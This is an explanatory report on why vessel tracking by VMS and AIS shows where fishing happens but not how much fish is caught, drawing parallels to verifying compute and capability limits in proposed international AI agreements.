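# Why tracking where an activity happens does not verify how much of it happens: fishing limits and AI agreements

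## What a limit counts and what a tracking system reports

A catch limit is the largest amount of one fish stock, usually in tonnes, that fishers may take in a given period. Governments set catch limits to keep stocks from shrinking, and many also track fishing vessels by satellite to enforce fishing rules. Tracking shows where a vessel went, but a catch limit covers the fish in the hold and, under many rules, the fish that the crew threw back. Even with a perfect track, officials must still find the weight and species of the catch by other means. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty. Several would have states declare or locate the specialised chips that companies use to build AI systems, but the limits would apply to the computation used to build a system or to what the finished system can do.

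### One fishing trip

NOAA Fisheries manages fishing in US federal waters. Its *Regional Vessel Monitoring Information* sets out the rules for vessels with a commercial permit for reef fish, such as snapper and grouper, in the Gulf of Mexico. Each vessel must carry an approved tracking unit that transmits its position at least once an hour, day and night, and the owner or operator must declare the trip and the gear before leaving. A four-day trip therefore gives the authorities at least 96 position reports. Each contains the vessel's identity, the date, the time and the location, according to *Vessel Monitoring System Program*, an archived NOAA description of the scheme. Software can work out speed and heading from successive reports.

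On the fifth day an officer ashore therefore knows which vessel went out, when it left harbour, which grounds it visited, how long it stayed on each and when it came back. The officer does not know whether the hold contains two hundred kilograms or four tonnes, because two vessels could follow the same course at the same times and one could return full and the other empty. The reports also do not separate snapper from grouper, which live on the same reefs but count against different limits, and they do not record the undersized fish that the crew threw back.

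Catch is everything a vessel takes out of the water. Landings are the part it brings ashore, and discards are the part it throws back, often dead or dying. If a crew hauls up 3 tonnes and lands 2.4, the discards are 0.6 tonnes. A limit on catch counts all 3 tonnes, while a limit on landings counts only 2.4, although the stock may have lost nearly 3 tonnes either way.

To set a limit, scientists usually first estimate how large the stock is and how much fishers can remove in a year without depleting it. Managers then set the limit, which may be higher or lower than the scientists advised, and divide it into shares, called quotas, for countries, fleets or individual holders. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tracking Fishing Vessels Around the Globe* describes one common form, in which an individual, a community or an association receives a percentage of a fishery's total catch. If the limit is 1,000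 tonnes, a holder with two per cent may take 20 tonnes, and the catch from each trip counts against that amount.

The vessel's operator keeps the initial running total by entering the weight of each species caught in a paper or electronic logbook. This entry is a declaration by the regulated party about its own activity. The operator has a motive to record too little, since leaving fish out of the logbook leaves more of the quota to catch.

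### Two tracking systems

The unit on the Gulf vessel is part of a vessel monitoring system (VMS). It fixes its position by GPS and sends it by satellite to the fisheries authority, which decides how often the unit reports. Pew gives a range of once to 24 times a day. The US programme monitors more than 4,000 vessels, according to the Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Vessel Monitoring System Reimbursement Program*. Marshall and Gallagher's *FAO Technical Guidelines for Responsible Fisheries*, written in 1998 for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, calls VMS a "co-operative" system because it covers only vessels that carry a working unit.

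The same unit can also carry catch reports, which often causes confusion about what VMS measures. The unit sends position reports automatically, but the operator has to type in catch figures, and Marshall and Gallagher rated those figures less reliable for that reason. Pew lists quota tracking among the uses of VMS, but only in combination with electronic catch reporting, so the tonnages still come from the operator. Marshall and Gallagher did expect the faster link to make under-declaring riskier, because a skipper who must send a figure straight after each haul commits to it before knowing whether an inspector will be waiting at the quay.

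The other system, the Automatic Identification System (AIS), is public. Ships use it to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio to nearby ships and shore stations, chiefly to prevent collisions. In 1998, when the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping body, was still discussing the proposal, Marshall and Gallagher already thought fisheries officers might find a use for it. Satellites now pick up the signal far from land. VMS data go to the authorities in confidence, but anyone with a receiver can collect AIS data, so researchers outside government rely heavily on AIS, although crews can switch it off.

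### Correct and complete declarations

Verification means checking whether a claim is true, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The definition applies to a logbook as well as to a data centre. In this report, the verifier is the party that checks, and the operator is the skipper, company or state whose activity is checked.

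A declaration can be incorrect, meaning that something it states is false, or incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something it should include. Suppose a logbook entry records 2 tonnes of snapper. If the fish were grouper, or weighed 3 tonnes, the entry is incorrect. If the crew did catch 2 tonnes of snapper but also caught half a tonne of another species and didn't record it, the entry is correct but the declaration is incomplete.

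Nuclear inspection shows why the distinction matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. For about twenty years it concentrated on the material and facilities that states had declared. In 1991 it uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a state under its inspection. The programme lay outside what Iraq had declared, so even careful checks of the declared sites had not protected against it. The agency then set out to strengthen its ability to verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct (IAEA 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). According to the glossary, absolute assurance is impossible, and the agency seeks to give "credible assurances".

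Completeness is the harder half to verify because nobody has pointed out what is missing. In fishing, the omission can be a box of fish left out of a plausible entry, a whole trip with no entry, or a vessel that the authorities do not know about. Position data help detect the missing trip. The Gulf Council, which drafts fishing rules for the Gulf of Mexico, chose a position device to check how many trips hired fishing boats were making. Managers could then estimate the number of departures without relying on operators' reports and compare it with the number of trip declarations and logbooks they had received. A departure with no logbook is evidence of an incomplete declaration. But this comparison cannot distinguish a logbook that omits half the fish from a complete one, and it cannot detect an unknown vessel, which carries no position device.

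A correct and complete declaration can also show a violation. For example, a holder with 20 tonnes of quota who truthfully declares 25 has exceeded the limit. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that a declaration is accurate from checking that the declared activity obeys the rule.

### From location to composition

Getting from a vessel's track to what a catch limit counts takes four steps. The first is location, meaning where the vessel was and when. The second is the amount of activity, which for a vessel is its fishing effort, counted in days, hours, hooks or net hauls. The third is the amount of the regulated thing, here tonnes of fish. The fourth is which species those tonnes contain and how much of each the crew discarded. Each step requires information that the previous one does not supply. Converting hours to tonnes, for instance, requires knowing how much fish the vessel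 catches per hour, which varies with the gear, the season and the skipper.

AI has a similar chain, which takes a few terms to describe. An AI chip is a computer chip built to do the arithmetic of AI systems efficiently, and Nvidia's H100 is a common example. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, sometimes tens of thousands of them, with their power supply and cooling. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. As *AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains, people use nearly the same word for a quantity and for a rate. A petaFLOP is a quadrillion (10^15) operations, while a petaFLOP per second is a speed. A machine running at that speed for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP.

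Training produces an AI model. A computer runs an enormous quantity of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining one petaFLOP per second, would need about 116 days to do that much arithmetic. Running a trained model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference. It uses the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings.

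| Step | Fishing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the vessel was | Which site or country the chips are in |
| Amount of activity | Days, hours or hauls of fishing | Operations the chips performed |
| Amount of the regulated thing | Tonnes caught | Size of a training run, in FLOP |
| Composition | Species, and the share discarded | What the trained model can do |

The second and third AI rows have the same unit, which can hide the difference between them. The second counts everything the chips did, including inference and work unrelated to AI, while the third counts only the operations that went into one model. The last row is the loosest match between fishing and AI. An inspector can open a box on the quay and see what species is in it, but a verifier can't see a model's capabilities by looking at its internal numbers and has to test for them. In AI, even the first step is a long one,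 which Baker and colleagues describe as "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used".

How far along the chain a verifier must go depends on the rule, and some fishing rules require only the first row. NOAA Fisheries' *Vessel Monitoring System West Coast* states that officials in the Pacific Coast groundfish fishery use position data mainly to monitor fishing in relation to closed areas. For a ban on entering an area, position is nearly all the evidence needed. A ban on fishing there requires a little more, since a vessel may only be passing through. Catch limits sit in the third and fourth rows. Marshall and Gallagher noticed this mismatch between catch limits and position data, and suggested changing the rules to suit the tracking system. If an area has a catch limit, managers could confine each voyage to that area. A port inspection would still establish the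 size of the catch, and the track would show that the vessel hadn't fished anywhere else. This would cause the fleet some inconvenience.

Draft AI agreements also mix different kinds of rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty, covers any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which is a rule about hardware. It also subjects training runs above a set number of FLOP to monitoring by an international authority, which is a rule about work done. An inspector who has found and counted every chip in a cluster knows whether the first rule applies to it, but for the second knows only how much computation the cluster could have done. Other possible rules concern what a model can do, such as one requiring that it score below some level on a test of dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues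 caution that, for all of these, even a well-verified technical rule may fail to serve the policy behind it, and whether it does needs a separate analysis.

### Why regulators begin with location

Tracking is attractive to an authority that has to watch a large area with few people. According to NOAA Fisheries' *VMS Program Codifies Requirements*, enforcement staff cannot check every boat, and an official of the agency's law enforcement office says the main benefit is "to cover more area with fewer people". Patrol ships and aircraft are commonly the most expensive part of enforcement, as Pew notes, and position data let officers send them where they are most likely to find violations. In 1998, Marshall and Gallagher considered the alternative of satellite radar images, which cost between $2,000 and $4,000 for a scene about 100 kilometres square and did not identify the ships.

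Tracked vessels also report their positions every hour, at night and in bad weather, almost anywhere at sea, whereas an inspector who boards a vessel sees only one moment of one trip. When something looks wrong, authorities can ask for a position every 15 minutes.

Before VMS, authorities largely had to take operators' word for where they had been, and even an honest skipper had a reason to be vague, because a good fishing ground is a valuable commercial secret. A GPS fix that the vessel sends automatically is much harder to dispute than a logbook, though it can still be faked. US regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, define "spoofing" as reporting a false position or vessel identity, and Marshall and Gallagher discuss blocked antennas, cut power, and removed or cloned units. An authority can design the device to resist these attacks or leave evidence of tampering,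 but it has no comparable safeguard against a number that a person makes up.

AI policy focuses on chips for similar reasons. Training data and algorithms take up little physical space, and electricity has many other uses, so Baker and colleagues argue that computing hardware is the resource a verifier can account for with the least intrusion. Frontier training takes thousands of chips for months. The chips are kept in buildings, and a verifier can check roughly where one is, for instance by timing its response to a server in a known place.

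## What a fishing vessel's track proves

A track is a list of positions and times. Inferring a finding from that list, such as "the vessel trawled on this bank for six hours", takes several steps, and each step adds an assumption about what the crew did between reports.

### From positions to fishing

How often vessels must report their position varies widely. *RFMO Vessel Monitoring Systems* (Koehler, 2022) compares the rules of the international bodies that manage fishing on the high seas. The Atlantic tuna commission requires a position every two hours from most vessels and every hour from purse seiners, which encircle schools of fish with a net. In the eastern Pacific, longliners, which set long lines of baited hooks, need only report every four hours. In the US Northeast, scallop vessels generally report every 30 minutes and groundfish vessels every hour.

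Some units also transmit speed and heading. Those in the Northeast send only position and time, so analysts calculate an average speed by dividing the distance between two reports by the time between them. This average can mislead. If a trawler that reports hourly steams at 8 knots (nautical miles per hour) for 20 minutes and then drifts for 40, its average speed is 2.7 knots, which is also a typical speed for towing a net. Towing can also look like steaming. If reports are four hours apart, two hours of towing at 3 knots and two hours of steaming at 8 average 5.5 knots, which looks like steaming throughout. A vessel that turns between reports also appears slower than it was, because the calculation assumes it traveled in a straight line. *A Step Towards Seascape Scale Conservation*, a study of UK records, compared calculated speeds with transmitted ones for 40,681 fishing trips and found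 a significant correlation on only 79% of them.

Analysts usually identify fishing positions with a speed filter, because most gear works only within a narrow range of speeds. Palmer and Wigley (2007), in *Validating the Stock Apportionment of Commercial Fisheries Landings Using Positional Data*, built filters for four gears used in the Northeast. Trawler speeds clustered around 2.8 knots, which they took to be towing, and 8.0 knots, which they took to be steaming. They counted all positions with speeds between 2 and 4 knots as fishing.

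Palmer and Wigley then tested the filters for trawls and scallop dredges, both of which a vessel drags along the seabed. GPS recorders had logged a position every ten seconds on four trips, together with the exact times when the gear was down. No such recordings existed for gillnets and longlines, which stay in one place until the crew hauls them. For all four gears, they could compare the track with the records of observers, who sail on a sample of trips and note where and what the crew catches. The last column of the table gives the share of observed trips in 2005 for which the track and the observer's records showed fishing in exactly the same statistical areas, which are the numbered blocks on the fisheries service's charts.

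| Gear | Speed counted as fishing (knots) | Fishing labelled correctly | Other activity labelled as fishing | Trips with the right areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom trawl | 2.0–4.0 | 99.2% | 31.8% | 80.3% |
| Scallop dredge | 2.5–6.0 | 98.3% | 69.3% | 65.4% (17 of 26) |
| Gillnet | 0.1–1.3 | not tested | not tested | 83.8% |
| Bottom longline | 0.1–1.3 | not tested | not tested | 97.1% |

The filters rarely miss fishing but often label other activity as fishing. If a trawler and a scallop dredger each spend 100 hours at sea and fish for 60 of them, these error rates would give about 72 hours of apparent fishing for the trawler and 87 for the dredger. The trawl figure may overstate the error, since some of the mislabelled time was spent setting and hauling the net. The test covered only two trips for each gear. Palmer and Wigley cite a British study in which adding the vessel's direction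 to the filter cut false positives by only 0.7%.

Results from Ireland are similar. Gerritsen and Lordan applied a simple speed rule to Irish data in *Integrating Vessel Monitoring Systems (VMS) data with daily catch data from logbooks*. *Spatial Heterogeneity in Fishing Creates de facto Refugia for Endangered Celtic Sea* used the same rule and reports that, for otter trawlers, a band of 1.5 to 4.5 knots identified fishing correctly in 88% of cases. Identifying fishing was harder in the UK study because its database often lacked the vessel's gear. The study had to use one speed band for trawls, gillnets and longlines together, and it labelled 47% of all positions as fishing.

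The tracks of small boats are difficult to interpret for other reasons. *Identifying fishing grounds from vessel tracks*, which covers boats fishing with creels (baited traps), lists the activities that a model mistook for hauling: mending ropes, putting bands on lobsters' claws, catching mackerel for bait, and stopping for tea or lunch. Vessels also move slowly near harbour, so *High resolution assessment of commercial fisheries activity along the US West Coast* discarded every position within 3 kilometres of a port. This left only about an eighth of the raw data, because most of the positions came from docked vessels.

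Even a perfectly labeled track would not measure the effort of gillnets and longlines. A gillnet can keep catching fish for days while the vessel is in port, but the track records only the visits to set and haul it. *Vessel Trip Reports Catch-area Reporting Errors* (Palmer 2017) therefore compared fishing time only for trawls. The yearly totals from tracks and logbooks were nearly identical in most areas, so the speed filter may be more reliable for a fleet's yearly total than for a single hour of one trip.

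### Rules that a track can and cannot settle

Officials can check some rules, such as a ban on entering an area, without a speed filter. If a rule limits days at sea, they need only the times of departure and return, which *Using Vessel Monitoring System Data to Identify and Characterize Trips* reconstructed from positions for vessels in Alaska's pollock fishery. Positions can also show port calls and crossings into or out of a country's waters. In all these cases the track alone can be enough proof, provided that the tracking unit was working and nobody had tampered with it.

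Many rules set conditions on both a vessel's position and its catch, and a track can verify only the position. One rule for blue ling, a deep-water fish, covered two areas west of Scotland and allowed a vessel to keep no more than 6 tonnes per trip. On reaching 6 tonnes, the vessel had to stop fishing, leave, and stay out of both areas until it had landed the catch. It also could not throw any blue ling back. A track can show that a vessel left and did not return before landing, but not whether it had caught 6 tonnes or 9 when it left, or whether the crew threw the excess back.

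Where vessels may cross an area but not fish in it, a vessel's track proves that it was there but only suggests that it fished. Whether that evidence is strong enough depends on what the authority wants to do with it.

### Positions as evidence in court

The Devon and Severn Inshore Fisheries and Conservation Authority, a local British regulator, prosecuted the skippers and owners of two vessels for illegal fishing, using only positions from the vessel monitoring system (VMS) as evidence. The defendants won on appeal in 2018 after a three-week hearing but still had to pay costs of £150,000, Oliver reports in *VMS data alone 'not enough to prosecute'*, an article in the trade paper Fishing News.

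In July 2019 the fisheries minister, Robert Goodwill, wrote that position, heading and speed were not by themselves "sufficient to prove to the criminal standard that a vessel was fishing". He attributed this view to the Marine Management Organisation, England's main fisheries regulator. The organisation itself told Fishing News only that it judged each case on its merits and could not say with certainty whether it would act on a single source of evidence. Local authorities had already brought several prosecutions that relied only on vessel monitoring system (VMS) data, and more were pending.

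Barrie Deas, then head of the National Federation of Fishermen's Organisations, accepted that VMS could support enforcement but objected to using it without a sighting or a boarding: "a dot on a screen is a dot on a screen". Fishermen also pointed out that many accusations never reach a court, because the regulator can impose a fine directly. They feared that skippers would admit to things they hadn't done rather than risk legal costs on the scale of the Devon case. In another case, VMS showed several apparently inadvertent incursions into a seasonal closed area, and the regulator combined them and suspended the vessel's licence.

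Published error rates favor the fishermen when the evidence is a single position or a short run of them. If a filter labels nearly a third of a trawler's non-fishing activity as fishing, one slow hour inside a closed area proves little. Many hours of passing back and forth over the same ground at towing speed are much harder to explain innocently. But errors also come in runs, because a crew that stops to mend gear may stay slow for hours. A prosecutor therefore can't treat ten slow positions as ten independent pieces of evidence. American officials use positions in court, and *Vessel Monitoring System Program* describes them as substantial evidence, which leaves room for other evidence.

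### When a track corrects an amount

A vessel's track can correct the tonnes recorded for a stock when officials know the weight of the fish but not which stock they came from. In the US Northeast, cod from the Gulf of Maine and cod from Georges Bank belong to separate stocks, and officials count the catch from each. Dealers weigh the fish when the vessel lands. Officials then divide the weight between the stocks according to the areas the captain entered in the logbook. If the captain fished in both areas but listed only one, officials assign some of the fish to the wrong stock.

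Palmer and Wigley used tracks to check these accounts. For each trip they took the logbook's total for a species and divided it in proportion to the time the vessel had spent fishing in each stock's area:

landings from stock A = total landings × (hours fished in A ÷ hours fished in all areas)

If a trawler lands 10 tonnes of cod after fishing for 24 hours on Georges Bank and 6 hours in the Gulf of Maine, the method divides the catch by hours fished and assigns 8 tonnes to the first stock and 2 to the second. The total comes from the logbook, so if the captain left out a tonne, it is missing from these estimates too. The method also assumes that an hour of fishing yields the same catch everywhere, which matters even more when there is no declared total to divide.

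Logbooks and vessel tracks were both checked against observers for 1,664 trips between 2004 and 2006. When a vessel had fished in a single area, logbooks agreed completely with the observer on 94–96% of trips and tracks on 88–91%. Tracks did slightly worse because the speed filter sometimes added an area that the vessel had only crossed. When a vessel had fished in several areas, logbooks agreed completely on only 5–17% of trips and tracks on 68–75%. Nearly all the partly wrong logbooks listed too few areas.

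For most stocks these mistakes changed the totals by less than 5%, but for small stocks the effect could be large. On the observed trips of 2005, observers recorded 768 kilograms of yellowtail flounder from the southern New England stock, while the tracks gave 1,030 kilograms and the logbooks 21,088. The logbook error of about 20 tonnes was small compared with the roughly 780 tonnes of yellowtail that observers recorded on those trips, but it made landings from that stock look 27 times larger than they were. In the full set of matched trips for 2005, logbooks assigned this stock 61.9% more than the tracks did. Captains were overstating their catch from a scarce stock, so the errors do not look like an attempt to hide it.

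That changed for some stocks after May 2010, when managers replaced limits on days at sea with quotas covering landings and discards. Quota holders could now save money by reporting cod from a stock with little quota as cod from a more plentiful one. Palmer repeated the analysis for 2007 to early 2016. For cod from eastern Georges Bank, he saw little sign of bias before 2010, but in 2012 and 2013 the landings he estimated from tracks were more than ten times what the logbooks reported.

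Over the same years, captains became somewhat better at listing the areas they fished. On trips to several areas, the share of captains' lists that fully matched observers' records rose to more than 40% by 2015. Both trends are possible because a captain can list two areas correctly and still enter the cod under the wrong one. A track can show that an area is missing from the list, but it is much weaker evidence of how many fish came from each area.

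Palmer concluded that the misreporting was real, because the average gap between logbook and track estimate was under 250 kilograms per trip with an observer aboard and over 500 without one. Fishermen had suggested that the gap came from the special trawl required on eastern Georges Bank, which lets cod escape. An hour there would catch less cod than an hour elsewhere, so dividing the catch by time would assign too much to the eastern stock. But the trawl's design is the same whether or not an observer is aboard, so it does not explain the difference between observed and unobserved trips.

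He was less sure about cod and haddock from the Gulf of Maine. Compared with observers, the track method assigned too much to both stocks, so part of the apparent misreporting there may come from the method. His 2009 article with Wigley found no such bias, but it pooled species, stocks and years, which can hide errors in opposite directions.

Palmer also added the estimated errors to the official catch. If the track estimates are right, the corrected figures for three stocks exceeded the commercial fleet's limit in two or more years. The errors were concentrated in a few vessels. In the four cases he examined in detail, between 13 and 22 vessels accounted for 80% of the under-reporting. He recommended using tracks to choose which vessels to investigate, but did not think they could replace accurate logbooks. His proposed remedies included confining a vessel to one area per trip unless it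 carried an observer.

### Vessels without a public track

All of this depends on having a track, and about 75% of the world's industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking data, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden*, which summarises a 2024 Nature paper. Researchers compared ships' broadcast positions with satellite radar and optical images, taken from 2017 to 2021, of the coastal waters where most industrial activity takes place. They used machine learning to judge which of the vessels without a matching broadcast were probably fishing.

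"Public tracking" here means AIS, not VMS. A vessel missing from AIS may still be reporting every hour to its own government, so the 75% is not an estimate of illegal fishing or of vessels unknown to the authorities. European Union rules, for example, have required VMS on fishing vessels over 15 metres since 2003. Not all vessels have to broadcast on AIS, according to the European Space Agency's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* (2024). The same article quotes an official who applied the figure to all "vessels at sea", although the study found that only a little over 25% of transport and energy vessel activity was missing.

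*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected* (2025) gives a somewhat lower share. It found industrial fishing vessels in 47% of the world's coastal marine protected areas between 2022 and 2024, and 67% of the detections had no match in public tracking. The share was about the same outside protected areas, according to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*. This study and the earlier one covered different waters, so the lower figure does not show that tracking has improved.

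Vessels that don't broadcast may also differ from those that do. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* reports that AIS is more common on larger vessels and in richer countries' fleets. Of the few hundred vessels on the international list of illegal fishing vessels, only a handful broadcast in 2020 and 2021. An authority that relied on AIS alone would therefore probably miss some of the vessels it most needs to check.

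Radar can detect such vessels, but it is less reliable for small boats, and radar satellites pass over less often than AIS reports arrive, as National Fisherman's *How satellites and AI track illegal fishing in protected oceans* explains. Radar can still test a closed-area rule across a whole region. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in strictly protected areas, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. A radar detection shows that a vessel was there when the satellite passed, but gives no information about its catch.

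### Using position to check the cameras

Australia uses VMS to check whether another monitoring system is working when it should be. Longline vessels in its Eastern Tuna and Billfish Fishery must carry electronic monitoring, which consists of cameras and sensors whose recordings reviewers ashore compare with the logbook. When a camera system stops reporting, the vessel may be in port with its power off, or it may be fishing unrecorded.

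Emery, Noreiga and colleagues (2026), in *The capability of electronic monitoring to measure logbook reporting performance*, describe how the Australian Fisheries Management Authority has dealt with camera systems that fail to report since 1 January 2025. It added the systems' positions and status reports to the software it already used for VMS. When a system fails to report, the software alerts an officer, who checks the vessel's VMS position to see whether it is in port or out fishing. The officer then contacts the operator and, if they can't fix the fault remotely, may order the vessel back to port. Emery and colleagues report that the authority has since received more status reports and that operators have had more systems serviced before fishing, but they give no figures.

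In this arrangement, the officer uses the position report to tell when a camera recording should exist, not to measure the catch. An operator therefore cannot pass off a gap in the recording during a fishing trip as time in port. The check still depends on the VMS unit, and if both systems stop working, the officer must find the vessel some other way.

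## Estimating tonnes and species from fishing time

A speed filter turns a vessel's track into an estimate of fishing time, which is one measure of fishing effort. Fisheries scientists relate effort to tonnes with a short equation:

catch = catchability × effort × stock size

Stock size is the weight of all the fish in the stock, averaged over the period. Catchability is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, uses the density of fish on the fishing grounds instead of stock size, which gives the same result as long as density rises and falls in proportion to stock size.

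In an invented example, a stock averages 100,000 tonnes over a year and one day's fishing takes 0.005% of it, or 5 tonnes, so a fleet that fishes for 4,500 days catches 22,500 tonnes. Tracking provides only the number of fishing days, and that number includes errors from the speed filter. The 0.005%, called catchability, depends on the net, the sonar and the skipper, which can differ between two vessels with identical tracks. The stock size comes from a stock assessment, a statistical estimate that can easily be wrong.

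If the assessment could be 20% too high or too low, the stock is between 80,000 and 120,000 tonnes, a day yields 4 to 6 tonnes, and the fleet's 4,500 days yield 18,000 to 27,000 tonnes. With a catch limit of 20,000 tonnes, the fleet may have stayed 2,000 tonnes under it or gone 7,000 tonnes over, and tracking the vessels cannot show which. The fleet breaks the limit once its average catch passes 4.44 tonnes a day. Counting the days more accurately would not narrow this range, because all of it comes from uncertainty about the size of the stock.

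In real fisheries the yield can vary much more than this. *CPUE standardization for the offshore fleet taking into account increases in efficiency* (Pastoors and Hintzen, 2022) lists jack mackerel catches by fleet on the high seas of the South Pacific. In 2015, Korean vessels averaged 55 tonnes per fishing day and European Union vessels averaged 166. The EU fleet's average fell from 172 tonnes in 2008 to 109 in 2010.

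### Catch per unit of effort

Catch divided by effort is the catch per unit of effort (CPUE), which according to the equation equals catchability times stock size. If catchability stays constant, CPUE halves when the stock halves, so scientists use CPUE as an index of stock size. They rely on it heavily for tuna, because most internationally managed tuna fisheries have no independent survey of the fish.

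CPUE figures usually come from logbooks, which is a problem for anyone using tracks to check declared catches. If every skipper in a fleet leaves a tenth of the catch out of the logbook, the fleet's CPUE will be a tenth too low, and multiplying it by the tracked days will give an estimate that matches the false logbooks. The estimate is an independent check only if the CPUE comes from trips on which someone other than the skipper, such as an observer, measured the catch.

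CPUE can also stay high while a stock shrinks. Many fish gather in schools, and vessels go to where the schools are, so a crew may fill its net almost as quickly from a small stock as from a large one. Scientists call this hyperstability. Hoyle writes it as CPUE = α × (stock size)^β, with β less than 1. If β is 0.5, the stock can lose three quarters of its fish while CPUE falls by only half. Better equipment can also keep CPUE high as a stock shrinks, because it raises catchability, which increases α.

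A verifier can estimate this year's tonnes from fishing time and this year's catch per day, without knowing how much of that catch rate comes from a plentiful stock and how much from good equipment. Managers setting the limit do need to know, because better equipment can keep the catch per day steady while the stock shrinks. If they take a steady catch rate as proof of a steady stock, they may set the limit too high, and a fleet could keep to it every year while depleting the stock.

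### How a day of fishing gains power

Catchability tends to rise because skippers keep finding better ways to locate and catch fish. Hoyle cites a study of Australian prawn trawlers in which a GPS receiver without a plotter raised fishing power by 4%. Adding a plotter, which draws the vessel's course on a chart, brought the gain over trawlers with neither device to 7% in the first year of use, 9% in the second and 12% in the third, as skippers learned to use it. By another estimate, better radio communication doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners in the 1950s. Tracking itself probably contributes, since skippers can now follow their competitors' public AIS positions. Regulation can prevent such improvements, as it did in the Dutch herring fishery, where it blocked almost all innovation for more than 300 years.

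In *Ecology and Society* in 2019, Palomares and Pauly reviewed 51 estimates of how fast fishing power grows. Pastoors and Hintzen give the review's overall figure as 2.4% a year. At that rate fishing power doubles in about 29 years, which fits the UBC announcement's description of ten boats having the power of twenty a generation later. *Technological development in fisheries management*, an earlier review, puts the average rise at 3.2% a year. Hoyle cites a model of the world's fisheries in which 5% a year best explained twentieth-century catches, though part of that figure reflects efficient fishing methods replacing less efficient ones.

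The table shows how these rates compound. The last column gives the number of fishing days needed after twenty years to catch as much as 1,000 days did at the start, assuming the stock is unchanged.

| Yearly rise in catchability | After 10 years | After 20 years | Days equal to 1,000 original days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | +27% | +61% | 622 |
| 3.2% | +37% | +88% | 533 |
| 5.0% | +63% | +165% | 377 |

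At 2.4% a year, a manager who held a fleet to 1,000 days for twenty years would in effect have raised the limit by 61%. A verifier who kept using the yield per day from the first year would make the same mistake and estimate 10,000 tonnes when the true catch was about 16,000. (In AI, better algorithms similarly increase what developers get from each unit of computation.)

None of these rates is a constant that a verifier can apply to any fishery. Most of the 51 estimates fall between 2% and 4%, and Palomares and Pauly found that the shorter the study, the higher the rate. Their fitted formula is

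yearly rise in per cent = 13.8 × (length of study in years)^−0.511

which gives 4.3% for a ten-year study and 1.3% for a hundred-year one. They suggest that researchers tend to publish short studies when a powerful new technology has just arrived, which would make the short-term rates too high for general use. Hoyle thinks the long-term rates are probably too low, because long studies tend to miss equipment that owners add to existing vessels and the knowledge that crews build up. Pastoors and Hintzen concluded that nobody can measure the rate directly in a fishery like jack mackerel. They tried values from 0% to 5% and proposed 2.5% as the base case.

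The rate also depends on how managers define effort. A crew that learns to set its net twice a day instead of once has raised its catchability if managers count effort in days, but has used more effort if they count each set of the net.

### A limit written in days

Managers can avoid converting days into tonnes by writing the limit in days. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), eight Pacific island states, do this with the territory of Tokelau. Their Vessel Day Scheme covers the world's largest tuna fishery, where about 250 purse seiners fished in 2018, according to FAO's *Adaptive management of fisheries in response to climate change* (2021). Staff of the PNA's office helped write the chapter on the scheme.

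The members first agree a Total Allowable Effort, which the PNA rules define as the maximum number of fishing days in a year for all licensed purse seiners in their waters. They divide the total among themselves, largely according to how much fishing each country's waters had in recent years. Each country then sells its days to fishing companies, at or above an agreed minimum price. Countries can also trade days with one another, which matters because the tuna move thousands of kilometres east during El Niño and back west during La Niña.

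The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) lists limits of 45,033 days for the PNA and Tokelau and 1,500 days for Japan, but it lists New Zealand's limit as 40,000 tonnes of skipjack and Indonesia's as 70,820 tonnes of tuna. Complete, unfalsified vessel tracks provide most of what is needed to check the limits in days, but they do not establish whether a fleet stayed within a limit in tonnes.

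Counting fishing days still requires a judgement about what the vessel was doing. Days spent searching for tuna count, even if the crew never sets the net. Hamer and Teears (2026), in *Examining indicators of effort creep in the WCPO purse seine fishery*, explain that most days a vessel spends in a member's waters initially count as fishing days, and the company pays for them. The operator can then claim back days that meet set criteria for not fishing. The starting figure therefore comes from position reports, and the operator has to justify any reduction.

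Logbooks turned out to be a poorer measure of fishing days than tracks. Since about 2010, crews have increasingly recorded searching as transit, which does not count as fishing, so logbooks have undercounted fishing days and made the catch per day look higher than it was. Hamer and Teears now count days by applying a simple rule to each vessel's position and speed from VMS. Their totals are higher than the scheme's official count after operators' claims, partly because a vessel moving between fishing grounds can look like it is searching, but the two series rise and fall together.

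### What happened to the catch per day

Hamer and Teears expected the catch per day to rise, because a company that pays for each day has a reason to catch as much as it can in that day. The catch per day varied from year to year but showed no trend between 2008 and 2024. Sets per day stayed just below one, and the catch per set did not rise either.

The big improvement came before the scheme. Tuna gather under floating objects, and from the 1990s crews increasingly used their own rafts, with satellite buoys that reported the rafts' positions. The catch per set on floating objects rose from 1990 until about 2007 and then levelled off, although newer buoys also carry sonar that estimates how many fish are below. Hamer and Teears suggest that the sonar may not be accurate enough to raise catches. They also point to rules that stop a vessel from following a raft into waters where it has no days,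 and that charge larger vessels more for each day, which discourages owners from building bigger ones.

To separate better equipment from a growing stock, they divide the skipjack catch per day by the estimated weight of the skipjack stock:

catchability in a given year = (catch ÷ fishing days) ÷ stock size

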